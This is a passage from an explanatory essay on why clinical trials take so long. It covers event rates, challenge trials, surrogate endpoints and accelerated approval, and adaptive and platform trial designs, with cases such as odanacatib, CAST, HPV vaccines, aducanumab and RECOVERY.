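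Merck also could not recruit everyone at once. It enrolled about 1,500 women between November 2007 and March 2008, and an independent committee reviewed nine months of safety data before the other 15,000 could join. Enrolling them took most of 2009. In July 2012 Merck announced that it would stop the trial early because the drug clearly worked. The hazard ratio for hip fracture was 0.53 in the final analysis.

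Merck later abandoned odanacatib because it increased the risk of stroke. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the whole programme took 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. Companies may no longer have to count fractures, since FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density after 24 months of treatment as a substitute.

### Why the COVID-19 vaccine trials were fast

Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020. By mid-November, 170 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The trial took less than four months to show that the vaccine had an efficacy of 95%.

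The high event rate only partly explains the trial's speed. The placebo group had 162 cases in about 2,200 person-years, or about 7% a year, roughly 14 times the rate of hip fractures among women taking a placebo in the odanacatib trial. Pfizer and BioNTech also enrolled about 44,000 people within months, since almost any adult could catch the virus. The effect lag was very short too, as the two groups began to diverge about 12 days after the first dose. An osteoporosis company with enough money could match the enrolment, but not the event rate or the lag.

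Even then, Pfizer had to wait for the two months of median safety follow-up that the FDA wanted before it could apply for authorisation.

An outbreak can end before researchers can test whether a vaccine prevents the disease. A trial of two Ebola vaccines in Liberia planned to enrol about 28,000 people in 2015, but cases fell so sharply that the researchers stopped enrolling at 1,500 and studied immune responses and safety instead. More money would not have helped them test whether the vaccines prevented Ebola, because too few people were still catching it.

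### Enrolling people at higher risk

Doubling the event rate halves the person-years a trial needs. A Scandinavian statin trial published in 1994 enrolled 4,444 people who already had heart disease and followed them for a median of 5.4 years. About 12% of the placebo group died, compared with 8% of the statin group, a clear reduction in deaths from all causes that WOSCOPS could not show in a similar time with more participants. But the Scandinavian trial did not settle whether people without heart disease should take statins. *Dyslipidemia* concludes that trials in such people have to be large, long or both.

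Fracture rates also vary widely between trials. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* lists the rates of fractures outside the spine in 15 trials. Among women without diabetes who took a placebo, the rate was 60 per 1,000 person-years in a risedronate trial that enrolled women who already had spinal fractures, and 22 in the odanacatib trial. To detect a 20% reduction with 80% power, a trial would need about 11,700 person-years at the first rate and 32,300 at the second.

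Merck accepted the lower rate because doctors cannot ethically leave women at high risk on a placebo for years when effective osteoporosis drugs already exist. Healio (2021) reports that placebo-controlled trials must therefore be limited to people at low risk, which makes the trials larger, longer and more expensive. Merck excluded women who had already broken a hip unless they could not or would not take an existing drug. As a result, it planned to enroll about twice as many women as the largest earlier osteoporosis trial had.

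A company can compare its drug with an existing one instead of a placebo, which allows it to enrol people at high risk. But two effective drugs usually differ less from each other than a drug does from a placebo, so the trial needs more events.

Alzheimer's researchers have tried to enrol people who are almost certain to develop the disease. The DIAN-TU trial recruited people with inherited mutations that cause it, often in middle age. The trial started in 2012, and in 2020 researchers found that the drug solanezumab did not help. Although they knew who would become ill, they still had to wait years for the disease to progress. Families with these mutations are also very rare, and a drug that works for them might not work for people who develop Alzheimer's at 80.

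### Infecting volunteers deliberately

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. They know when exposure will happen and can expect many of the unprotected volunteers to fall ill, so they need far fewer people. The cholera vaccine Vaxchora won FDA approval in 2016 largely because of a challenge trial with 197 volunteers. The vaccine was 90% effective in those who drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination and 80% effective in those who drank them after three months. However, the researchers still had to wait three months to measure protection at three months, and they would have had to wait five years to measure it at five years.

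Researchers can run a challenge trial only if the disease is mild or they can treat it reliably. They usually choose healthy young adults, who may respond differently from the infants or old people who most need the vaccine. The dose and route of infection may also differ from those in natural infection. A challenge trial in Oxford with about 100 adults found that a typhoid vaccine was 55% effective by its main measure. In a later trial with 20,000 children in Nepal, it was 82% effective against typhoid caught in everyday life. The challenge trial showed that the vaccine worked, but its main result would have been a poor guide to how many cases the vaccine would prevent in Nepal.

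Challenge trials also take time to prepare, because researchers must manufacture a suitable strain of the virus or bacterium, find a safe dose and obtain ethics approval. British researchers infected their first volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in March 2021, three months after regulators had authorised the first vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials. The method might save more time in a future epidemic if preparation began earlier, or if natural infections were scarce. It cannot be used for osteoporosis or Alzheimer's disease, because researchers cannot quickly induce these diseases in volunteers.

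### Would very effective drugs need only short trials?

Amodei's suggestion that better drugs might need only one-year trials is right about the number of events. The table below uses Schoenfeld's formula and assumes 80% power, 3,500 people and a control-group event rate of 5% a year. The last column applies the approximate lag formula above.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Wait with no lag | Wait with a one-year lag |
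|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,830 | 17 years | 19 years |
| 0.8 | 630 | 4 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 247 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 65 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.3 | 22 | 10 weeks | 1.5 years |

Improving a drug's hazard ratio from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the number of events a trial needs by about 90% and saves more than three years, with or without the lag. This requires a better drug but no change in regulation. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 saves only another six months with the lag, because by then the lag accounts for most of the wait.

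The bottom row is less reliable than the others. *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld's sample size formula* (2026) notes that the original derivation calculates the available information as if the treatment had no effect, which is inaccurate when the effect is very large. For a vaccine with 95% efficacy, the formula gives about four cases, and no regulator would approve a vaccine for healthy people on that basis. Pfizer and BioNTech planned for 164 cases because they wanted to show that efficacy was above 30%, not merely above zero, and did not know in advance how well the vaccine would work.

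Merck did not know its drug's hazard ratio in advance either. If it had planned for the 0.53 it eventually found, it would have needed only 104 hip fractures for 90% power, less than half its target. Early stopping recovers some of the extra time spent waiting for fractures, and better prediction might recover more by letting companies plan for larger effects with confidence. But a company that plans for a hazard ratio of 0.5 is likely to miss a real benefit if its drug's ratio is 0.8.

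A short trial also cannot show how long an effect lasts. In Pfizer and BioNTech's longer follow-up, efficacy against COVID-19 fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. This decline was not yet visible in November 2020. Once the vaccine had been shown to work, the companies offered it to the placebo group, so the randomised comparison gradually disappeared and durability became harder to study. For a pill that people take for decades, or a gene therapy that they receive once, durability may matter as much as the initial effect.

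One-year trials are therefore realistic for a drug that acts within weeks, prevents a common event and has a benefit that doctors can keep checking after approval. Some cancer drugs and many vaccines may meet those conditions. A drug that prevents fractures might meet them if its effect were large enough and the company could enrol enough people. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease probably would not, and a trial of a drug meant to slow aging itself would take even longer.

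Effective drugs can also make the next trial longer. IFP reports that Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard bone researcher, warned in 2008 that partly effective osteoporosis treatments were making it harder to prove the value of new ones. Suppose a drug halves the event rate in the earlier example from 5% a year to 2.5% and becomes the standard treatment. A trial of a new drug that reduces the remaining events by 20% would still need 630 events, but it would take 28,000 person-years instead of 14,000 to observe them.

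## Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Surrogate endpoints can shorten the wait for events. One such endpoint is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. For metastatic breast cancer, *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a median progression-free survival of 7.1 months and a median survival of 21.6 months. If events occur at constant rates, a trial would record progressions or deaths about three times as fast as deaths alone.

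Some surrogates also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Few women in an osteoporosis trial break a hip, but researchers can measure every woman's bone density. These advantages don't matter, however, if a drug improves the measurement without improving patients' health.

### A marker can predict survival and still mislead

Suppose 100 cancer patients receive the existing treatment and another 100 receive a new drug. The table shows how many are alive after two years.

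| | Existing treatment | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank | 16 of 20 (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Tumour did not shrink | 32 of 80 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All patients | 48 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

Patients whose tumours shrank lived longer in both groups, and the drug shrank 50 tumours instead of 20. Yet 48 of the treated patients are alive, the same number as without the drug. If survival depended only on shrinkage, 60 would be alive (80% of the 50 whose tumours shrank plus 40% of the 50 whose tumours did not). The 30 patients whose tumours shrank only because of the drug did no better than if their tumours had not shrunk. This could happen if the existing treatment mainly shrinks slow-growing tumours, so that shrinkage is a sign of milder disease and not the reason patients live longer.

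Tumour shrinkage has a patient-level association with survival here, meaning that patients whose tumours shrink more tend to live longer. To replace survival as a trial's endpoint, it would also need a trial-level association, meaning that drugs that shrink tumours more tend to extend survival more.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate, which requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the clinical endpoint. Researchers usually check this with four criteria.

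- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the clinical endpoint.
- The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint.
- Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about the clinical endpoint.

If *T* is the clinical endpoint, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, the last criterion is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The invented drug fails it, because among patients whose tumours shrank, 80% survive on the existing treatment and only 56% on the drug. Real trials rarely give such a clear answer. A trial with too few patients may miss such a difference. Even if one drug meets all four criteria, the next may act differently or have a dangerous side effect that the surrogate does not reflect.

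Researchers therefore plot the drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the clinical endpoint for each of many trials, and fit a line through the points. R² is the share of the variation in clinical effects that the line explains, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. This method requires many completed trials. According to *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes*, summary results from a few trials cannot give a reliable estimate, although researchers who have individual patients' records can sometimes compare hospitals instead of trials.

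The fitted line also gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict some clinical benefit. Suppose each extra percentage point of bone density predicts 8% fewer fractures, with a 95% prediction margin of 16 percentage points either way. A drug that adds one point could do anything from reducing fractures by 24% to increasing them by 8%. The threshold is two points, where the predicted reduction is 16% and the worst case is no effect. If the margin were 40 percentage points, the threshold would be five points of bone density, and a company might never find a drug that reached it.

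### Heart-rhythm drugs and HPV vaccines

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, randomising only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate endpoint. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

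Patients with the extra beats were more likely to die, but suppressing the beats did not prevent deaths, and the drugs could cause fatal heart rhythms. Both drugs would have looked successful in a trial that measured only the extra beats.

Vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) had a much better surrogate: precancerous lesions. Lasting infection with certain types of HPV causes nearly all cervical cancer, but the cancer usually takes more than a decade to develop, and the lesions appear first. Doctors remove serious lesions when they find them, so researchers could not ethically wait to see which would become cancer.

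The FDA licensed the vaccine Gardasil in 2006 based on its effect on precancerous lesions. One of the main trials enrolled about 12,000 young women and followed them for an average of three years. Among women who had not been infected with the two main cancer-causing types of HPV, 42 in the placebo group developed serious lesions linked to those types, compared with one in the vaccine group.

The first strong evidence on cancer itself came 14 years after licensing. A Swedish study of nearly 1.7 million girls and women, published in 2020, found that those vaccinated before the age of 17 had an 88% lower rate of cervical cancer than those who were unvaccinated. The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Lesions worked as a surrogate because they are a step between infection and cancer, and the vaccine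 prevents the infection that starts the process. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a step towards death.

### Why bone density took 12 years

Researchers can test a surrogate only in trials that also recorded the slow outcome. IFP's *Proxy Praxis* describes how a group of academics tested bone density as a surrogate for fractures in the SABRE project, which started in 2013. By then, doctors had been measuring bone density for decades, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it alongside fractures, so SABRE needed no new trials.

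Even so, the group took until 2018 to collect and analyse records from more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials. Many datasets had changed owners through mergers or licensing deals, and each transfer required legal negotiations. SABRE had about $2 million for the whole project, less than 1% of the cost of a typical fracture trial. Dennis Black, one of its leaders, told IFP that hiring more people to obtain and manage the data would have sped up the project.

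SABRE also had to overcome doubts raised by fluoride, which increased bone density in an earlier trial without reducing fractures. IFP explains that fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or help the body build it. For both spinal and non-spinal fractures, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density* (2025) also concludes that the relationship applies to drugs that work in different ways, though another drug as unusual as fluoride could still be an exception.

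The group sent its first formal submission to the FDA in 2018. In March 2024 the agency promised a decision by January 2025, but it didn't make one until 19 December 2025. Most of the 12 years was therefore institutional time, and a better-funded project could have shortened it. Each fracture trial had taken years, and nobody could have validated bone density without those trials. Researchers would have to run such trials first for a new biomarker, and IFP thinks validation could then take several decades under the current system.

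A trial that uses the new surrogate, bone density, must take more than 24 months, because the accepted measurement comes after 24 months of treatment. IFP cites estimates that such trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost under $100 million, but its estimate of less than 18 months is too short. The FDA says that fracture trials can take two to five years, so follow-up could be up to three years shorter with the surrogate. Enrolling several hundred women instead of more than 10,000 should save additional time. The lower cost may matter even more, since small companies cannot afford fracture trials.

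### How much time do surrogates save in cancer?

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, examined the trials behind 188 uses of 107 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2017. The FDA relied on response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) for 71 uses, on progression-free survival for 65, and for the other 52 on overall survival or, in three cases, patients' own reports of their health. The researchers measured each trial's length from the enrolment of the first patient to the date the company closed the data for analysis. If that date was missing, they estimated it from the enrolment period and the typical time to the outcome.

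The main comparison covered 167 trials in advanced cancer. The median trial took 33 months with overall survival or patients' reports as the endpoint, 31 with progression-free survival and 25 with response rate. The two-month difference for progression-free survival could easily have been due to chance.

The time savings were larger after Chen and colleagues adjusted for enrolment rate and the number of earlier treatments patients had received. Progression-free survival was then associated with trials 11 months shorter (95% confidence interval 5 to 17), and response rate with trials 19 months shorter (13 to 25), against an estimated 46 months for a survival trial. Enrolment explains part of the increase, because response-rate trials enrolled a median of 9 patients a month, compared with 32 in survival trials, and so lost some of the time they had saved on follow-up.

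The paper also estimates what would happen if the FDA stopped accepting surrogates for cancer drugs. The change would add 19 months to trials for 38% of uses, 11 months for 34% and nothing for the rest, an average of 11 months. Adding this to a median development time of 7.3 years gives 8.2 years, an increase of 12%.

That is much less than the 3.0 years that Brown and colleagues associated with accelerated approval. Both estimates could be right, because Chen and colleagues compared only the trials that led to approval. Amgen, for instance, did not have to finish a phase 3 trial before sotorasib was approved, and a comparison of the trials that led to approval does not count the time this saved.

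Chen and colleagues could not adjust for how deadly each cancer was. Companies are most likely to use survival as an endpoint when patients die quickly, so replacing surrogates with survival in slower cancers would probably add much more than 11 months. The study also excludes drugs that failed to win approval, and its results may not apply to other diseases.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. It has four steps.

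1. The company runs a trial that shows an effect on a surrogate. The surrogate doesn't have to be validated, but the FDA must consider it reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.
2. The FDA approves the drug, and the company can start selling it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients really benefit.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the drug to regular approval. If it fails, or if the company does not carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw approval.

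The FDA also grants regular approval based on surrogates, without requiring these steps. Blood pressure is a long-accepted surrogate. New blood pressure drugs need only lower blood pressure, because earlier trials showed that this prevents heart attacks and strokes (Ellenberg, 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*). Cancer surrogates usually have weaker support, but RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates.

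### How often later trials confirm a benefit

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to regular approval, after a median of 3.1 years. Another 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were still pending.

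Conversion does not necessarily mean that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant gain in survival. Some of the others may have missed a real gain, for instance because control patients later took the drug, but many were not designed to measure survival. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs with accelerated approval, all the confirmatory trials again used surrogates as their main endpoints instead of the slower clinical outcome.

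The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer after a trial found longer progression-free survival. According to *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology*, later trials found a smaller effect on progression, no improvement in survival and more side effects, and the FDA revoked the approval.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the benefit to patients of earlier access to 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It covered about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, or about five months per patient on average. Three uses of drugs for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the total, and almost half of the uses added nothing. The main estimate counts a use as adding nothing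 if no survival data exist, so it could be too low.

These results suggest that accelerated approval can be very valuable when a drug works well, but that surrogate results are a poor guide to which drugs will work well. Drugs that work well also tend to convert to regular approval sooner. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs that improved survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the rest.

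### The 2022 reform and recent decisions

Some companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trials more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. Congress responded in 2022 by giving the FDA explicit power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or start within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also set conditions for the trial, and RAPS's *Accelerated approval* says these may include enrolment targets and deadlines.

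Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Part of that difference is due to the head start, since a company that begins its trial two years before approval will probably finish sooner after approval, even if the trial takes just as long.

Requiring an early start to the confirmatory trial can also delay access to a drug. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* reports that, under a January 2025 draft, the FDA may sometimes require companies to finish enrolling patients in that trial before approval, with possible exceptions for rare diseases. If enrolment takes two years, patients could have to wait most of that time for the drug. The company must also pay for a large trial before it can sell it.

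The FDA has since become more openly cautious about surrogates, though it still accepts them. Its 2026 draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness says that a clinical endpoint "is preferred when feasible", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA also refused to approve ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug. According to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*, the agency's objections included that the drug extended progression-free survival only modestly relative to its added side effects and did not significantly extend overall survival.

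Yet in August 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment, after tumours shrank in 24.2% of 91 patients who took it with another drug. Complete survival data are due in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives* reports that the maker expected its cash to last only into early 2027, so the confirmatory trial may depend on sales of the drug or new investment.

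The September approval of camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, was more controversial. In its trial, patients had regular blood tests for a mutation that makes tumours resistant to their current hormone treatment. When the mutation appeared, half switched to camizestrant immediately and half stayed on the old treatment. Median progression-free survival was 16.0 months with the switch and 9.2 without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026). But FDA reviewers pointed out that the trial did not test whether switching at that moment was better than waiting until a scan showed growth. Patients who wait might get the same benefit later. The FDA's advisers voted 6 to 3 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, but the agency approved the drug and required confirmatory studies.

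In February the FDA made one trial, instead of two, its default requirement for approving a drug, so companies may soon have to answer more questions after approval. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* found that hundreds of the post-approval studies the FDA had already ordered were delayed.

### The dispute over amyloid

Researchers still disagree about whether clearing amyloid from the brain is a good surrogate in Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials of its antibody aducanumab in 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. In the complete data, people on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA's advisers opposed approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because aducanumab clears amyloid plaques, which it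 considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial early, so researchers never settled whether it worked.

Lecanemab has better evidence. In an 18-month trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease, scores on an 18-point scale of memory and daily function worsened by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with a placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval that July, so using the surrogate made the drug available only six months sooner. Donanemab, another antibody that clears plaques, also slowed decline.

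Supporters of the surrogate argue that earlier antibodies failed because they removed too little amyloid or removed it too late. Critics reply that a difference of 0.45 points may be too small for patients or their families to notice, and that these drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Lecanemab's trial is good evidence that a drug that clears amyloid can slow decline a little, but it is not enough to predict how much benefit a given amount of clearance will bring. That prediction requires a trial-level association between clearance and benefit, and too few large trials have tested plaque-clearing drugs to estimate one well. Trials in people with symptoms also cannot show whether clearing amyloid earlier prevents the disease.

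### How the length of trials affects what companies study

A long wait for results can also stop companies from starting a trial. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread. The US National Cancer Institute paid for a trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread, which took 18 years because those patients live much longer.

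US patents last 20 years, and companies usually file them before human trials begin. A drug that needs an 18-year trial would therefore have almost no patent protection left when it reached the market. Companies may also care too much about quick returns, and Budish and colleagues could not tell which of the two does more to discourage long trials.

To see whether this affected research in general, they matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers that had not, and fewer than 500 for cancer prevention.

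Budish and colleagues used leukaemias and lymphomas to test whether early cancers offer fewer promising ideas for drugs. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that companies can routinely use blood counts instead of survival in trials for these cancers. These trials therefore do not have to take longer when patients live longer, and their number did not fall as survival rose. For cancers in general, the number of trials fell more steeply among privately funded trials than among publicly funded ones. Both results suggest that long trials discourage investment, especially by companies.

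Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because companies couldn't use surrogate endpoints for cancers other than blood cancers. Williams (2019) shows in *What inventions are we missing?* that the figure comes from comparing survival gains in blood cancers with those in other cancers, a difference of 1.07 years per patient. The calculation assumes that other cancers would have improved as much if companies could have used surrogates for them too. But blood cancers may have been easier to treat for other reasons, such as how easily the diseased cells can be sampled, so the true loss could be much smaller.

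## Adaptive, platform and Bayesian trials

Surrogate endpoints give researchers something to measure sooner, and adaptive designs let them act on results before the trial ends. Researchers may stop the trial, change its size or drop a treatment under rules written in advance.

### Stopping early

In a group-sequential trial, an independent committee analyses the results at planned points and can stop the trial if the answer is already clear. Each extra analysis raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing and the committee declares success whenever the difference between the groups exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With one analysis, the chance of a false positive is 5%. Adding a second analysis halfway through raises it to about 8%, and ten evenly spaced analyses raise it to about 19%. The second analysis less than doubles the risk because the final analysis includes the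 data from the first half, so a chance difference in that half often shows up in both.

The boundaries that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 bring the total back to 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. At look *k* out of *K*, the difference must exceed

c × √(K/k) standard errors

where statisticians choose *c* so that the overall risk is 5%. For two looks *c* is 1.98, so the committee needs 2.80 standard errors halfway through and 1.98 at the end. The final test is hardly stricter than if nobody had looked.

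Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential trials*, calculate the savings for a trial of agomelatine added to antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. With a single analysis, the trial would need 214 patients for 90% power. With two O'Brien–Fleming looks, it would need 109 patients for the first and a maximum of 218. (The test is only for benefit, so the boundaries are a little lower than those above.) If the drug works as well as the researchers hoped, the trial has about a 39% chance of stopping at the first look, and the expected number of patients is 175. That is 18% fewer than with a single analysis, although the maximum is four patients higher.

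Wason, Brocklehurst and Yap (2019), in *When to keep it simple*, warn that a trial that stops early for benefit may overestimate the drug's effect, because chance may have made the results look better at that point. They also warn that stopping early leaves less evidence about safety and about particular groups of patients.

### When everyone has already enrolled

The figure of 175 applies only if researchers know each patient's outcome on the day the patient joins. In the agomelatine trial, the outcome was a symptom score after 24 weeks, and the researchers planned to enrol everyone within seven months. The 109th patient would join after three and a half months, but the committee could not analyse that patient's result until month 9.5, two and a half months after enrolment was due to end. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that, with this delay, the two-look design would enrol 217 patients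 on average, three more than the trial with no early look.

It could still finish sooner, because the committee would not have to wait for the remaining results. If patients join at a steady rate, the expected duration is

m + (t/N) × E

- m is the time from joining to the outcome.
- t is the time it takes to recruit the maximum number of patients, N.
- E is the expected number of patients whose results the committee needs.

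For the agomelatine trial this gives 6 + (7/218) × 175, or 11.6 months, compared with 12.9 for the simple trial. The saving of about five weeks comes entirely from the second term, because no stopping rule can reduce *m*.

For trials with two to five looks, Mukherjee and colleagues found that at least half of the expected saving in patients disappears once the outcome takes longer than a quarter of the recruitment period to observe. If recruitment lasts two years, a two-month delay removes 21% of the saving with two looks and 34% with five. The loss is larger if recruitment speeds up as more hospitals open, because more patients then join while the committee waits for outcomes.

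In a liver cancer trial called Immunotace, an adaptive design would have had no benefit because enrolment would have finished by the interim look. The researchers planned to enrol 70 patients at two a month and to look at the results once 46 of them had been followed for a year. The 46th patient would join in month 23 and reach one year in month 35, when the 70th patient joined. Wason and colleagues report that the team switched to a simple design. If the trial had recruited one patient a month, 12 places would still have been open at the interim look, and the adaptive design would have been more useful. Researchers could pause enrolment while they wait, but this lengthens the trial and is usually impractical.

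TAILoR, a trial of telmisartan for insulin resistance in people with HIV, did better. Its outcome took 24 weeks to measure, but recruitment was due to last 28 months. *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials* estimates that about 78 people joined while the researchers waited for the interim results, and that this reduced the expected saving by 16% if recruitment was steady and by 35% if it rose throughout.

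The rule of thumb about a quarter of the recruitment period applies to trials that measure every patient at a fixed time after joining. It doesn't apply to event-driven trials, where fractures or deaths keep accumulating among people who enrolled long ago. Merck had finished enrolling patients for its fracture drug odanacatib more than two years before it stopped the trial, so the early look at the data shortened follow-up but didn't reduce enrolment.

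### Joining the phases together

A seamless phase 2/3 trial removes the gap between the two phases. Patients first receive one of several doses or the control treatment. At an interim analysis the researchers choose a dose, and the same hospitals continue enrolling patients to receive either that dose or the control. The final analysis can include patients from both stages. Because the researchers picked the dose that looked best, its early results probably overstate its benefit, so statisticians have to correct for the selection.

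In a planning example, *Seamless phase IIa/IIb adaptive design with the same primary endpoint* estimates that running the two parts of phase 2 as separate trials would take about 42 months: 16.5 to find out whether the drug works at all, a six-month gap for decisions and regulatory advice, and 19.5 to find the dose. A combined trial would take about 32 months, including a six-week pause. The gap would account for most of the ten months saved, and much of the rest would come from recruiting fewer patients.

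Nobody measured that saving, but it could be large, because gaps between phases may account for about two and a half years of a typical drug's development. To avoid the gap before phase 3, a company has to plan that phase before it has phase 2 results. If those results raise a question the company did not plan for, such as whether the drug works only in some patients, it may still need the gap.

### Platform trials

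In a platform trial, hospitals test several treatments for one disease under a single protocol and compare them with a shared control group. Researchers can add new treatments later, and they stop testing each treatment when they have an answer. Sharing a control group reduces the number of patients needed. Four separate trials with 60 people in each group need 480 people, whereas a platform trial with four treatment groups and one control group of the same size needs 300.

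Hardy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*, simulated trials of four antibiotics for drug-resistant infections, with death within 28 days as the outcome. In their smaller scenario, four separate trials starting six months apart took 32 months in total. A platform that tested all four antibiotics from the start took 19 months, but this comparison favors the platform because it assumes the fourth drug is ready 18 months earlier. When the drugs joined the platform six months apart, and each had its own simultaneous controls, the platform took about 22 months.

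Nearly all of this benefit goes to the later drugs. The fourth drug joined in month 18 and needed only about four months, against 14 in a separate trial. The platform already had about 180 hospitals by then, whereas a separate trial starts with none and, in the simulation, opens about ten a month. The platform therefore mainly saves institutional time. The first drug can lose time even as throughput rises. It took 13 months in its own trial but 19 in the platform that tested all the drugs at once, because five groups shared the patients.

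Slow outcomes also reduce the benefit of platform trials. Mukherjee and Wason (2026), in *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput*, simulated a platform with room for three treatments at a time and up to three analyses of each. The table gives the average number of treatments the platform could test per 1,000 participants when none worked.

| Time to outcome | 2 recruits a month | 10 recruits a month | 30 recruits a month |
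|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 17.0 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 6 months | 16.4 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| 12 months | 15.9 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| 18 months | 15.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Efficiency losses become severe when the outcome takes longer than about two-thirds of the time needed to recruit for one treatment. At 30 recruits a month, even a six-month outcome reduces efficiency by a third. Efficiency here is measured in patients, so a platform that recruits quickly wastes more patients but still finishes far sooner than one that recruits slowly. With immediate outcomes, the simulated programme needs 828 people, which takes 28 months at 30 a month and more than 34 years at two a month.

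### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, a British platform trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, is the best-known example of a fast trial. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), the investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. They closed the dexamethasone group on 8 June and announced on 16 June that this cheap steroid saved lives. The announcement came 99 days after drafting began and 89 days after the first patient enrolled.

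*Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* reports final 28-day mortality of 22.9% among the 2,104 patients assigned dexamethasone and 25.7% among the 4,321 who received usual care.

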